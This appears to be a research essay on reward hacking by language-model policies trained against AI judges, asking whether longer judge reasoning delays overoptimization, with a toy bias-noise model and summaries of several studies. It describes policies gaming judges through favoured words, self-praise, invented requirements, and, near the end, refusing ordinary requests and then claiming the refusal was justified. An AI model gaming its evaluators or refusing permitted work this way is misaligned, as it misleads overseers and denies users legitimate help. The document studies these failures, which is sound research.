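The fall in gold reward after its peak, or the plateau if there was no peak, is the relevant measure of the harm from stopping too late. This measure may matter most to developers who can't check gold reward often enough to notice the peak when it happens. They might reasonably prefer a judge that gives a slightly lower peak if quality declines slowly afterward.

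## Why might more thinking move the curve, and why might it not?

More thinking by the judge could raise peak quality, move the peak to a different KL divergence, or do neither. The result depends on which errors the extra thinking removes and which it introduces, because some errors make quality fall and others only slow its rise.

### Quality, bias and noise

Many judges score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write such a judge's score as a sum:

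score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything other than quality that the judge consistently rewards, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. Noise is the remaining error, which follows no pattern. Reward hacking means getting more and more reward from bias while quality stays level or falls.

Suppose a judge gives the response about boiling water on a mountain a 7 when it deserves a 3. Three of the four extra points might come from the judge's preference for fluent explanations, which would raise the score of any fluent response, and the fourth might come from chance.

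Researchers usually can't observe the three parts separately, so Wang and colleagues built a judge with a known bias. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric. A second copy checked for a single feature (certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise) and added a bonus of 0.5 if the feature was present. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each bias, once on general instructions and once on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and its total score kept rising while its rubric score levelled off or fell.

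On general instructions, the policy began to exploit the preference for certain words at about step 116 and the preference for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, while the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in bad ones. Learning to write better responses may therefore have also taught the policy to use the favoured words. Within each set of prompts, the policy exploited a feature sooner the more closely it was associated with good responses, but six runs can't establish the cause.

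More thinking may not remove all of a judge's biases. A judge that thinks for longer should easily discount self-praise, which has no bearing on quality. Detail and structure are harder to discount because good answers often have them, and a policy is likely to exploit the judge's preference for them first.

### Why noise alone can't make quality fall

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several ways that optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal. Three of them are useful for thinking about judges.

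Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting for luck. The highest-scoring responses tend to be good, but they also tend to be ones that the judge overrated by chance. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances V_X and V_e, Gao and colleagues show that

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V_X / (V_X + V_e)

With equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points better. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Optimizing harder against a score with this kind of noise therefore can't make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for noise confined to a narrow range.

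Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes responses into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and true reward no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limits. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example for reward models, since a preference for longer answers can hold throughout the training data but fail for much longer answers. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the fall in true reward in their experiments, and so for most of β, while regressional Goodhart reduces α.

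Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with different goals works against the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to do this. A policy that writes persuasive justifications for bad answers would come closer, but reinforcement learning can produce such text even if the policy has no goals of its own.

### When errors are extreme or uneven

The result for noise assumes that very large errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they aren't. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows. That probability shrinks much faster in a normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

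Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a hundred raises its average score by about 15 points, at a KL distance of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 one time in ten thousand, its average score rises by about as much, at a KL distance of 0.002 nats. Almost all of its responses are unchanged, so its average quality hardly changes. Keeping a policy close to its starting point therefore does not protect against heavy-tailed errors.

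A judge that scores from 0 to 9 can't be wrong by more than nine points, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards prevent this failure. Scalar reward models have no such limit, but the two they tested appeared light-tailed. One of them, for example, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Real reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, yet quality falls when policies are optimized against them. They conclude that the errors must depend on quality.

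One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen without any bias. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its error has a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average. Among responses that score at least 1, average quality is 0.74. Among those that score at least 3, it is only 0.34, because nearly all of them are middling responses that the judge overrated by chance. As the threshold rises further, average quality recovers and approaches 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, which appears to be a mistake. So thinking that makes a judge exact on very good and very bad responses but leaves it erratic on middling ones could cause a fall in quality.

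### A toy model of the peak

A simple model can show how bias and noise affect the peak. It makes three assumptions:

- Quality, bias and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances V_X, V_B and V_e. Their sum, σ², is the variance of the score.
- Optimization multiplies the probability of each response by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to sum to one. This is called exponential tilting, and it gives the highest average score possible at a given KL distance. A larger λ means more optimization.
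- Raising average bias by b lowers gold reward by c × b². A small shift does little harm, like a slightly longer answer, but a large one does a lot.

Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean by λ times its variance and leaves its spread unchanged. Average quality therefore rises by λV_X and average bias by λV_B. The KL distance is λ²σ²/2, so λ = √2·d/σ. The gain in gold reward is

R = λV_X − c(λV_B)² = (√2·V_X/σ)·d − (2c·V_B²/σ²)·d²

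This is the best-of-n formula from 2022, with α = √2·V_X/σ and β = 2c·V_B²/σ². Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

d* = V_X·σ / (2√2·c·V_B²), with height V_X² / (4c·V_B²)

Noise affects the position through σ but not the height, because the trade-off between quality and bias stays the same. With more noise, the policy must move further to gain the same amount of quality, but it also picks up bias more slowly.

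The table uses V_X = 1 and c = 0.8. The last column gives the correlation between score and quality before optimization, as a simple measure of agreement.

| Judge | V_B | V_e | KL at peak | Height of peak | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Twice the noise | 0.5 | 1 | 7.8 nats | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| No noise | 0.5 | 0 | 4.7 nats | 1.25 | 0.82 |
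| A fifth less bias | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14.5 nats | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| No noise and a fifth less bias | 0.4 | 0 | 10.7 nats | 1.95 | 0.85 |

At the original judge's peak, the average score has risen by 5 points. Quality accounts for 2.5 of those points, and bias and noise account for 1.25 each. The extra bias does 1.25 points of harm, so gold reward rises by 1.25.

Removing all the noise makes the peak earlier but leaves its height unchanged. Reducing bias makes the peak later and higher. A researcher who looked only at the peak's position would rank the judge with twice the noise above the original, although neither produces a better policy than the other.

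The two effects can also cancel. If extra thinking removed all the noise and 7.5% of the bias variance, the peak would stay at about 6.25 nats but its height would rise to 1.46. An experiment could therefore find no delay even if extra thinking had made the judge better.

Correlation is also a poor predictor of the peak's height. Removing the noise raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.82 but does not raise the peak. Cutting the bias variance by a fifth raises the correlation only to 0.73, yet the peak is 56% higher.

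The model also shows how a judge with less bias could be worse. Thinking might remove common, mild biases but leave rarer ones that do more damage when a policy exploits them, which would raise c. In the example with a fifth less bias, the gain in height disappears if c rises by more than 56%.

The model is too simple to predict real values. It reproduces the best-of-n formula but not the reinforcement learning one, and it has no maximum score. It also keeps the variance of the bias fixed, but a judge's errors can change as the policy does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, reports a case in which a verifier went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

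### Noise that changes and errors that stay

In the toy model, the judge makes the same error every time it scores a given response, but a judge that samples its reasoning may make a different error each time. Liu and colleagues sampled their judges at a temperature of 0.7, so some of their reasoning judges' error varied from call to call.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by scoring the same response many times. The gap between the average score and the true quality is the fixed error, and the scatter around the average is the noise that changes with each scoring.

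If the evaluator's errors are random noise, redrawn each time it scores a response, reinforcement learning largely averages them out. Training takes more steps, but the curve of gold reward against KL distance should stay roughly the same. If an error is fixed, the policy gets the same undeserved reward each time and can learn to repeat whatever produced it, especially if many responses share the error.

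Best-of-n has no such averaging if the judge scores each response only once. All the noise then affects which response wins, so averaging the scores from several chains of reasoning should move the peak to a smaller n without making it higher.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much redrawn noise training can tolerate. They trained a policy with 8 billion parameters to solve Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results for its group of responses with probability p. Reversing the results reverses the update, so the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 20%, the average update keeps its direction but is 60% as large.

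The policy's average reward stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result (0.890) at noise rates up to 20%, and fell by about two points at 30%. The uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points at 20%. Noise that affected individual responses did somewhat more damage than noise that affected whole groups. Plesner and colleagues say that these tests don't cover persistent blind spots.

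Such blind spots can be far more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any wrong answer that contained a particular word. The policy ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Across the studies they surveyed, the structure of errors mattered more than their frequency.

Judges make plenty of both kinds of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored responses to 29 questions in 50 repeated trials, and about 45% of the variance in their scores came from differences between repeated scores for the same question. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judges and found that the typical spread between them was two to four times the spread between repeated runs of one judge. Some of the spread between judges is harmless, because adding the same amount to every score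 doesn't change which response wins.

### Why longer thinking might help

A judge that must score at once may have to rely on features it can recognize quickly, such as tone, length and layout. If it can reason first, it can recompute a figure, compare the response with each criterion, or check whether a long answer addresses the question. The easiest tricks then no longer raise the score, so training pushes the policy more toward better content. In the toy model, this means a smaller V_B and a later, higher peak.

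The judge might not need to catch a trick every time to stop a policy from learning it. In the arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy didn't exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, because the flaw gave too small an advantage. So a modest improvement in the judge could be enough. However, this result comes from flaws that researchers planted in a simple checker, and the outcome also depended on how often the policy stumbled on the trick at first.

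Thinking could also leave a judge with only errors that are hard to exploit. Wang and colleagues directly asked their policy to produce each feature that their judges favoured. It succeeded in 95–100% of attempts for the words, blessings and self-praise, but in only 66% for the fixed format. Once a policy began exploiting a preference, the format also spread more slowly than the other features. If a bad response can fool a judge only with a long, consistent and subtly wrong argument, a small policy may take a long time to learn to write one.

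Research on adversarial robustness gives some indirect support for the idea that more thinking helps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) found that more inference compute often made OpenAI's reasoning models harder to mislead, but less reliably when the rules were ambiguous. Criteria such as "helpful" are ambiguous, so judges of open-ended writing may benefit less from more thinking than judges of arithmetic. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald et al., 2025) found that extra compute mainly helped models that already had some robustness, and *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu et al., 2025) found that the benefit could reverse when the reasoning was exposed.

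### Why it might not help, or might backfire

A judge may form an impression early and use the rest of its reasoning to justify it. A fluent, plausible response provides much of that justification. In that case, more tokens make the verdict better argued but no more accurate. The way the judge organizes its reasoning may therefore matter as well as the length, including whether it commits to its own answer before reading the response.

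Thinking also can't supply a fact that the judge doesn't know and can't derive. A judge may be able to estimate the boiling point of water on Everest by reasoning, but it can't work out who won an obscure election. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning didn't consistently help on knowledge-intensive tasks and sometimes made results worse. Because more thinking doesn't correct errors that come from ignorance, a policy could learn to fill its answers with claims that the judge can't check.

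Longer reasoning can introduce mistakes. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested models on simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant puzzles or code inserted. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy on the questions with puzzles fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

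When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length on problems with five distractors, its accuracy was about 70% for its shortest attempts and 30% for its longest. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model may also reason for longer when it is already confused. The researchers also designed the tasks to expose this weakness, and the same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. But the weakness would matter in a judge, because the policy writes the text that the judge reads and could learn to add distracting material that makes the judge less accurate when it thinks for longer.

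In another test by Gema and colleagues, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models shifted from relying on sensible assumptions to relying on plausible but irrelevant features. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed the problem. This suggests that judges trained on scored responses may be less vulnerable to it than untrained ones.

Very long reasoning can also make answers less consistent. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made small reasoning models continue whenever they would have stopped. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Repeated answers from one of the models varied more as the reasoning grew longer. Splitting the same budget across several separate chains and taking a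 majority vote gave up to 22% higher accuracy.

If a judge behaved this way, the extra variation would be mostly redrawn noise. In the toy model, that noise would delay the best-of-n peak without raising it, so a judge that had become worse could appear to resist overoptimization for longer. The fall at 16,000 tokens came from forcing a model past its natural stopping point, so it may not apply to judges trained to reason at length.

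Finally, a judge that reasons about arguments may be persuaded by them. In a comparison of verifiers for mathematical answers that Gupta and Joshi report, simple patterns fooled verifiers that generate text in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only classify answers stayed robust. In training, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned text-generating verifier but not a classifying one. The two types also differ in ways other than writing out reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the weakness, only that a more elaborate evaluator can be easier to exploit. Liu and colleagues found signs that reasoning both helps and hurts, since their reasoning judges resisted the hacking that defeated non-reasoning judges but rewarded a new kind of deceptive response.

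The table gives the prediction for each mechanism, assuming that nothing else about the judge changes.

| Effect of more thinking | Position of peak (KL) | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Less fixed, patternless noise | Sooner | Unchanged |
| Less redrawn noise, reinforcement learning | Roughly unchanged, but fewer steps | Unchanged |
| Less redrawn noise, best-of-n | Sooner | Unchanged |
| Less bias | Later | Higher |
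| Less bias and less noise | Sooner, later or unchanged | Higher |
| More bias, from rationalization or distractors | Sooner | Lower |
| Remaining bias does more harm (higher c) | Sooner | Lower |
| More redrawn noise from very long reasoning, reinforcement learning | Roughly unchanged, but more steps | Unchanged |
| More redrawn noise from very long reasoning, best-of-n | Later | Unchanged |
| No harmful bias left that the policy can exploit | No peak followed by a fall | Gold reward keeps rising or levels off |

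## What happened when policies were trained against judges that thought for different lengths?

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing these predictions. They trained policies against judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that didn't, and compared reasoning judges that thought for different lengths. Gold reward collapsed under the non-reasoning judges, and among the reasoning judges it was higher when the judge thought longer. A later study of creative writing found that reasoning judges mostly did worse.

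### How the experiment worked

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b at high effort, gave scores from 0 to 9 to responses from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts and responses. About 164,000 of these scored responses became training data for the proxy judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so the same base model could become either kind of judge. Because of cost, the largest reasoning judge had 8 billion parameters.

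The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, which gave a reward of 1 for matching the gold score exactly and 0.89 for missing it by three points. This second stage mainly fixed formatting, so most of what the reasoning judges learned about quality came from imitation. It reduced the share of malformed outputs, such as those where the judge never stopped writing, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

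Liu and colleagues trained policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. They used eight responses per prompt, no KL penalty and about 117,000 prompts that were not used to train the judges. During each run, the training judge and the gold judge both scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts, which produced a proxy curve and a gold curve.

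All the judges were prompted to treat any response crafted to win a high score as very poor, because policies in preliminary runs had started writing such responses.

### With and without reasoning

| Judge size | Gold reward under a non-reasoning judge | Gold reward under a reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Rose, then collapsed | Reached a higher peak, then fell less |
| 4B and 8B | Rose, then collapsed | Kept rising |
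| 14B | Rose, then collapsed | Not tested |

Larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed the collapse and gave a higher peak, as larger scalar reward models did in 2022, but none of them prevented it. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty, at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, and every run showed similar reward hacking. They didn't repeat this test with other policies or with reasoning judges.

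When policies were trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, their gold reward rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The policies had found a way to exploit the gold judge too, so the faster rise is not evidence of better answers.

Gold reward never fell in these runs, and slow learning can't explain why. The policies ended close to the maximum proxy reward, much like the policies trained against non-reasoning judges, whose gold reward had collapsed.

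The 1.7B judges are easier to compare with earlier work because gold reward rose and then fell under both. Policies gained proxy reward faster under the non-reasoning judge, which could explain some of the difference in timing but not the higher peak under the reasoning judge. That peak is probably the study's best evidence that reasoning improves the curve itself. It is less certain how much the reasoning judge reasoned, since the original 1.7B model often skipped its reasoning even in reasoning mode, and the fine-tuned version may sometimes have done the same.

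The 14B non-reasoning judge, whose policies collapsed, agreed with the gold judge more than the 4B reasoning judge did on a test set of 738 responses. Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, was 87.82 for the 14B judge and 85.94 for the 4B judge.

### Low, medium and high effort

Liu and colleagues varied reasoning length by running the gold judge at low, medium and high effort and training a separate 8B judge to imitate each set of reasoning traces.

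| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement | Training examples | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 | 125,000 | High proxy reward soonest, most severe hacking |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 | 165,000 | Higher gold reward than with low effort |
| High | 982 | 89.34 | 164,000 | Highest gold reward on average |

In English, 43 tokens is a sentence or two, 200 is a paragraph, and 982 is more than a page. Each increase in effort made the reasoning almost five times as long. The first increase raised agreement by 6.1 points and the second by 3.4, so each further point of agreement required more thinking.

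Policies did better when the judges they were trained against thought longer. The improvement from low to medium effort was clearest for the policy that started from Qwen2.5, and high effort beat medium effort on average across policies. The comparison doesn't include the non-reasoning 8B judge, so it doesn't show whether the first 43 tokens of thinking helped.

The judges differed in more than how long they thought, and those other differences could also produce this ordering. If thinking length alone produced it, the result supports the prediction that longer thinking removes exploitable bias.

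### What else could explain the ordering

The low-effort judge had about a quarter fewer training examples than the high-effort one because Liu and colleagues kept an example only if the gold judge gave it the same score at the lower effort as at high effort. This kept the labels consistent, but it probably removed many responses that look good at first but are bad on inspection. A judge needs to train on such responses to resist a policy that learns to write them. The amount of data can't explain why the medium-effort judge did worse than the high-effort one, since their training sets were almost the same size.

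The high-effort judge also had far more of the gold judge's reasoning to imitate. If the training traces were about as long as the judges' own reasoning, the low-effort judge learned from roughly 5 million tokens, the medium-effort judge from 33 million and the high-effort judge from 161 million. The high-effort judge may have resisted hacking because it learned more about how the gold judge evaluates responses, rather than because it thought longer about each one. Separating these explanations would require varying how long a single trained judge thinks.

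Imitation could also have made the high-effort judge look better than it was. The gold judge scored every policy at high effort, so the high-effort judge had learned from the same style of reasoning that produced the gold scores. It therefore had the most opportunity to pick up the gold judge's mistakes, and gold reward can't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

Liu and colleagues plotted gold reward against training steps rather than KL distance, so the policy trained against the low-effort judge may also have hacked earlier partly because it moved away from its starting point faster. Differences in the level of gold reward are harder to attribute to speed, but the late surge complicates that comparison too. Suppose two policies would both eventually learn to fool the gold judge, one at step 800 and the other at step 1,300. In a run of 1,200 steps, the first would finish with a much higher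 gold reward, even if its answers were no better. Such a difference in timing could explain some of the gap between medium and high effort.

The study appears to have run each combination of judge and policy only once, and its curves have no error bars. A full run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, so repeating runs is expensive. The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges is large and appears with several judge sizes and policies, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The differences between effort levels could more easily be due to chance.

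Random seeds can change the timing a lot. Wang trained the same policy against the same 7-billion-parameter judge four times. The judge's rejection rate for wrong answers had halved by step 51 in one run and by about step 90 in two others, but not by step 150 in the fourth. His runs used only 64 responses per step, so runs with more responses per step may vary less.

The longest reasoning averaged just under 1,000 tokens. The judges could write up to 4,096, but most verdicts stayed well short of that limit. The study did not test judges that think for 5,000 or 20,000 tokens, where the benefit might continue, level off or reverse.

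### A later study in which reasoning judges did worse

The effort comparison by Liu and colleagues appears to be the only published experiment that tracks gold reward throughout training while varying how long the judge supplying the reward thinks. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also tracked gold reward, but with the judge's reasoning either on or off. They trained policies to write short stories, and the non-reasoning judges usually produced the better policies.

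The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It gave verdicts without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, which served as training data for proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning proxies learned to copy the gold verdicts, while the reasoning proxies learned by GRPO, with a reward for reaching the same verdict as the gold judge.

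The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned by online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the proxy judge chose the better one, and the policy was trained on those choices. The main comparison covers about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories, and the gold judge compared samples from different points and different runs.

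These comparisons were converted into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 means about 85%.

Reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size. But policies trained against them reached a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, and the peak was 126 points lower on average across all eight. From the peak to the end of the run, these policies lost an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the others. The table shows the four settings that used a 4B judge.

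| Policy size | Peak gold rating: non-reasoning minus reasoning | 95% interval | Gold peak under the reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 | Near the end |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 | Near the end |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | About step 320 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 | About step 130 |

The reasoning judge's disadvantage grew with policy size, and gold reward also peaked sooner for larger policies trained against that judge. With the 8B policy, it peaked at about step 130 under the reasoning judge and at step 450 under the non-reasoning one. Larger policies may find a reasoning judge's weaknesses faster, but Raychev and colleagues did not test that explanation. The intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons between stories, and each curve again comes from a single training run, so the true uncertainty is larger.

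In one of these runs, the policy clearly overoptimized against its judge even though the judge reasoned before giving a verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating from the judge it was trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions are comparable.

But the study doesn't show that reasoning caused it. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the non-reasoning judges by imitation, so the two groups differed in training method as well as format. More training could also make a reasoning judge a worse reward model. In a separate test, training against a 4B judge produced better policies when the judge had 250 training steps and 79.2% accuracy than when it had 300 steps and 82.3% accuracy.

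A smaller comparison avoids this problem. Raychev and colleagues also trained a 4B policy against the original Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning the judge, once with the judge's reasoning on and once with it off, so the judge's weights were the same in both runs. The policy's peak gold rating was slightly higher with reasoning on (542) than with it off (476). But in the run with reasoning on, the rating jumped from 414 to 542 in the ten steps before the peak, so a 66-point difference between single runs could easily be noise.

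The gold judge is another weakness because it did not reason, came from the same model family as the proxies, and was trained only on human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their original models on unfamiliar text. If so, the non-reasoning proxies might have scored well partly because they shared the gold judge's preferences.

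One concern is that with a 4B policy and a 4B non-reasoning judge, 94% of the stories at the gold peak had the same opening line. A different and much larger Qwen3 model also compared stories from policies at their gold peaks. It preferred stories from the policies trained against non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

### Why the two studies might disagree

In both studies, the proxy judges that did better had the same format as the gold judge. Reasoning proxies did better in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold judge reasoned, while non-reasoning proxies usually did better in Raychev and colleagues' study, where it didn't. Two studies can't establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if sharing the gold judge's errors mattered more than thinking. Scoring the same policies with both kinds of gold judge, or with people, could test this explanation.

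Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained could also explain the disagreement. The judges in the creative writing study never saw the gold judge's reasoning, since it produced none. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation stage and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies hacked them much as they hacked non-reasoning judges. The two studies therefore agree that a judge that has learned to reason only from whether its verdicts were right can still be easy to exploit.

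The tasks and the length of training differed too. Extra reasoning may help less with stories, whose quality depends more on taste. The creative writing comparison ended at about step 460, while gold reward under Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges began to surge only after step 700. Step counts aren't directly comparable between training methods, but a shorter run gives a policy less time to learn to fool the gold judge.

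Neither study provides a usable curve against KL distance. Raychev and colleagues recovered some KL values from old analysis files but could not fully reconstruct how these had been processed. A few of the values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL distance. Raychev and colleagues present them all as descriptive only.

### Experiments that report only final scores

Two other projects trained policies against judges that had learned to reason, but they measured quality only at the end of training. Those final scores can show which policy ended up better, but not whether either had already passed its peak quality.

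Hong, Yu and colleagues (*Think-RM*, 2025) built judges that reason at length before choosing between two responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used another model to write ten reasoning traces for each training example. They trained the judge on the longest trace that reached the right answer, then improved it with reinforcement learning. On fixed tests, the finished judges averaged about 1,000 to 1,800 tokens of reasoning. Comparison judges trained on short explanations averaged about 100 tokens when people wrote the explanations and about 400 when a model did.

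The researchers then trained policies on 3,000 prompts and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with reference answers from AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

| Judge used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.5% | 31.1% | 2,296 |
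| Scalar reward model | 27.5% | 33.1% | 2,300 |
| Short reasoning, human-written examples | 31.9% | 40.3% | 2,430 |
| Short reasoning, model-written examples | 31.7% | 41.1% | 2,408 |
| Long reasoning, picks the better response | 31.6% | 47.2% | 2,838 |
| Long reasoning, also rates how much better | 31.9% | 42.7% | 2,574 |

Policies trained against long-reasoning and short-reasoning judges have almost the same win rate once the benchmark adjusts for response length. Those trained against long-reasoning judges had a higher raw win rate but also wrote longer responses, so much of their advantage may come from GPT-4's preference for length. Hong and colleagues attribute the near tie to easy prompts. On a test set from the same source, the long-reasoning judges were 65.0% accurate and the short-reasoning ones 64.4%.

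The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking length. The short-reasoning judges combined four chains for each verdict, so those trained on model-written examples may have used about as many tokens in total as the long-reasoning judges. For the judge that only picked a winner, the reward was also divided by the length of the judge's reasoning, on the theory that a judge reasons longer when the choice is close. In that run, thinking length therefore directly changed how strongly each comparison affected the policy.

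In the second project, *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained image and video generators. They asked a judge whether one image was better than another and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. They varied the judge's size from 1 to 26 billion parameters. People rated how well the final images matched their prompts. For the image generator Seedream 3.0, the score rose from 74.1 before training to 74.9 with the smallest judge and 84.8 with the largest.

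The published training curves show proxy reward and how much it varied, but not human ratings over time. Rewards stayed more varied under the larger judges, which the researchers take as a sign of resistance to hacking. Varied rewards suggest that the generator had not settled on one kind of image, but they don't show whether people would have liked the images less as training continued.

Thinking length did not vary in these runs. The judges had learned to explain their verdicts, but to save time during policy training, the researchers read the probability of "yes" before the judge wrote any explanation. Adding explanations to the judge's training data still raised the final image score from 81.6 to 83.6, so the judge became a better training reward without thinking more when it scored. This is a single comparison in a different medium, but the high-effort judge in Liu and colleagues' study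 may also have benefited from its training, and not only from thinking longer when it scored, because it had learned from about 30 times as much reasoning as the low-effort one.

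## Did the gold judge in that study still measure quality?

By the end of training, the gold judge probably no longer measured quality. Liu and colleagues read responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a short essay on personal habits, for example, it refused without good reason and then wrote that the refusal was justified. The gold judge gave this response a 9, the highest possible score. The researchers inspected 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout.

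In its written reasoning, the gold judge wrongly accepted the policy's claim that the request was forbidden, concluded that refusing was correct, and noted no sign of manipulation, although it had been prompted to look for some. Liu and colleagues then changed the prompt's format, content and structure and added rules aimed at this trick. The gold judge still missed it, even though OpenAI had trained the model with similar attacks in mind.

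The published example comes from step 1,100, by which time gold reward had typically begun to rise sharply. Gupta and Joshi say the reasoning judges moved the hacking to the gold judge, but "spread" may be more accurate, because the training judges also gave the policies close to the maximum score.

### GPT-4.1 preferred these responses too

Arena-Hard-V2 is a chatbot benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. It has 250 creative-writing requests and 500 harder ones, such as programming and math problems. The table gives win rates after the benchmark adjusts for style.

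| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge that scores single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

GPT-4.1 gave both of these 8-billion-parameter policies higher win rates on creative writing than it gave its own responses. Without the style adjustment, the policy trained against the pairwise judge won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

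That policy used a somewhat different strategy. It answered the request, but invented extra requirements that its answer met, then praised the result. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and marked the opponent down for ignoring them. Under the gold judge, this policy kept doing well against GPT-4o, while a policy trained against a non-reasoning pairwise judge showed severe reward hacking. Pairwise training took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues tried it with only one starting policy.

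The other policy did much worse on hard prompts, possibly because the benchmark's instructions have GPT-4.1 write its own answer before judging hard prompts but not creative-writing prompts. This can't be the full explanation, since the pairwise-trained policy won 86.2% of comparisons under the same instruction. The policies that started from Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. So not everything that raises the gold judge's score works equally well on GPT-4.1.

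GPT-4.1 isn't a very independent check, because OpenAI made both it and the gold judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

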